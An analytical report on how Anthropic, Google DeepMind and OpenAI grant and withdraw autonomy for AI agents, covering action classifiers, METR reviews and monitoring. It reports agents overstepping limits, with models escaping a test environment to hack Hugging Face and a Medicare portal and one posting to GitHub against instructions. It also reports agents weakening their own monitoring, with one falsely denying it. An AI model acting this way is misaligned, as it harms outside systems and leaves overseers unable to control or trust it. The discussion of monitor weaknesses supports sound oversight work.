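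Anthropic tested the classifier on its own employees' work and on invented attempts to send data outside the company.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The mode's second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. After a wrongful block, the agent usually has to retry once, whereas a missed action could delete a colleague's work. Anthropic evidently decided that having fewer interruptions was worth the extra misses.

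The 17 per cent is also uncertain because it represents only 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The test therefore contains no overreach that everyone overlooked, and the classifier may do worse on such cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

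Anthropic states that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", but few users review that carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action separately let through 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. Comparing this with the classifier's figure makes it plausible that the classifier outperforms a tired programmer. It does not show that the classifier outperforms programmers in general, because Yan's participants had no software background and reviewed different actions.

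Anthropic had evidence from its own operations before it extended its agents' autonomy, as Harris recommends. Its log of agent misbehaviour includes one agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The mode also withdraws autonomy automatically after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The agent must then stop and ask a person, and if nobody is there to ask, the software ends the session.

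The later change of default is harder to justify on these figures. Anthropic's later tests favoured auto mode over manual review, but the company had designed the mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and the new default extended it to careful users. The published error rates come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a different model would need a new test. Customers can read the built-in rules and try the mode on their own code, but they cannot rerun the tests on Anthropic's internal sessions.

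### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

Anthropic also uses its models to help build their successors. The company doesn't extend this autonomy through any single permission, so outsiders have to look for its effects. If researchers delegate more of their work to AI, the company's models should improve faster. Speed is an imperfect sign of autonomy, because a researcher could work twice as fast with AI and still check everything. But faster progress leaves less time to build a track record for each model before the next one replaces it.

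Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and the company publishes reports on whether it has crossed the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

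The August report stated publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less sure. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and judged that this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

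METR then published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The table compares Anthropic's recent rate of improvement on well-specified tasks with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

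| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but research also includes choosing which questions to pursue, and AI's help with that is harder to measure.

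Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, but it also shows how competition can limit oversight even when a company invites an evaluator in. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know what is missing.

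On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A threshold that can be met on expectations lets a company prepare before the danger arrives. It also meant Anthropic did not have to settle whether its July models had crossed the threshold in August. The models were already speeding up research when METR began its assessment, so the outside evidence came after their autonomy had been extended.

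### Google DeepMind's 88 per cent

At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code in October 2026, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of its autonomy.

The meaning of the remaining 12 per cent depends on what "contribute" covers. If it includes reviewing the finished code, about one change in eight took effect with nobody involved. If it covers only help while the AI was working, people may have reviewed all of those changes before they took effect. A firm that requires prior approval for every change could therefore report the same percentage as a firm that requires none.

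In a public example from another part of Google, a model worked unsupervised for 11 hours, but engineers had to approve its changes before they were adopted. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* how the model searched for ways to speed up one of the company's software tools. Engineers reviewed six proposed improvements the next morning and accepted two, which cut one kind of delay by about 40 per cent in long sessions. Engineers made these decisions even though the codebase had nearly 17,000 automated tests. Six proposals in a demonstration for a product launch are too few to estimate how often the model is right, but they show that a productive run can include many changes that a careful engineer would reject.

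In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its research. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and it credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help offset a slowdown elsewhere, keeping the overall pace level. They may also reflect different standards for what counts as significant.

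The 88 per cent figure measures how involved people are, but not why they are involved or what would persuade Google to involve them less. Google may be waiting for evidence before it reduces their involvement, or its AI may still need help to finish the job. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent external testing of the model, but such testing does not verify how the company uses it. In 2026, METR published several reviews of internal risks or monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, but none at Google.

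### A withdrawal before the headlines

OpenAI has disclosed more about its failures than most companies. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of the earliest, which involved a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first made the model available to its staff for limited use. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models had given up.

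In one OpenAI test, staff told a model to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for internal messaging. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results on GitHub, and it bypassed the limits on its outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not take the information back, because other participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries.

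OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and built a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged all the misses to be minor. The company then restored limited access, and by late July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

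This is close to earned autonomy. The company withdrew access after failures that had done it little harm, and restored it only after new evidence. Gains and losses alone don't easily explain this, although the company also lost little by withdrawing access because few people were using the model.

OpenAI's evidence was less thorough than its procedure. It does not say how many situations it reran or what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught, and it describes no pass mark set in advance. If it had rerun 20 situations and the monitor had missed nothing serious, the rate of serious misses in similar situations could still have been as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The reruns also did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

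### When the test is the danger

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. The models also hacked four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to measure it fully.

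OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had therefore decided to leave the model unmonitored before it had evidence to justify doing so, and the evidence that emerged later went against that decision.

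The incident exposes a gap in the case for earned autonomy. A promotion rule depends on the organisation being able to learn about a system safely before trusting it. The invoice firm can do that in shadow mode, but a test of hacking ability requires letting the model act. OpenAI had in effect given the model a good deal of autonomy to find out how much it could handle. Containment has to be in place before tests like these, whatever the model's earlier record.

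In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

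Pachocki blamed the original mistake on a misjudgement of the model's capability, not a wish to save money. But the computing power needed for the check could also have contributed. A company will want a reason to run a check that uses that much computing power, and underestimating the model removes the reason. OpenAI had set the expected loss from an error far too low in the formula for when a review is worthwhile.

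By September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. *Path to Astra* defines this as being able, with suitable tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level needs stronger safeguards even during development. A better test score therefore leads to tighter control, whereas a simple promotion rule would grant more autonomy. Both rules can be sensible, because a payment system's accuracy is a reason to trust it with payments, while a model's skill at breaking into computers is no reason to leave it unsupervised on a network.

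### Pauses, disclosures and reviews

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run of this kind. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the sort used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers cannot yet match those industries' rigour.

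The company says the pause hurt its competitive position. If so, the pause counts against the strongest form of the cost view, which holds that nothing slows a developer down. But by then the Hugging Face breach had made headlines and legislators were considering new rules, so another public failure would have been very damaging. The earlier withdrawal of the long-running model is clearer evidence against that view because it happened before this scrutiny began.

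Other cases became public slowly. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one June case, an agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. That month, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supported a law that would require prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a developer's model breaks into.

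On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of the agents falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this could be a "benign" case of too much persistence, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. Even if it was benign, such behaviour makes an agent's track record harder to interpret. If an agent can reduce what the monitor detects, a month with no alerts may mean that nothing went wrong or that problems went unnoticed. METR had argued two weeks earlier that companies should protect the tools they use to monitor agents as carefully as they protect critical security systems.

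OpenAI's rules since then focus more on when a model can advance to wider use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the main safeguard is containment. Training runs have no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Once staff can use a model, the emphasis moves to testing and monitoring its behaviour.

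OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But if the August target of an alert within 30 minutes still applies, a model could act for half an hour before anyone knows to give that order. Detecting problems sooner would therefore improve safety far more than halting output faster.

The independence of these reviews depends on who conducts them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI has been rewriting that framework since August. If its leaders keep the final say, they will decide whether a model is ready while also being accountable for falling behind Anthropic and Google. Utah's officials had no such conflict of interest when they kept Doctronic in its first phase.

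### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators have begun to test the companies' controls directly. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. METR carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they also found a number of new weaknesses. The results show that both companies were relying on monitors with flaws they had not found, and that three weeks of one or two people's time was enough to find some. They do not show how often an agent would exploit such weaknesses by itself.

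METR has also published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. But as the redactions at Anthropic showed, an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation cannot insist on seeing everything, though a regulator may be able to.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that Meta had disclosed a similar incident. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models.

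The investigations may depend on whether the law covers models during testing. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine providers. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model once customers were using it, but not during tests like those in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.
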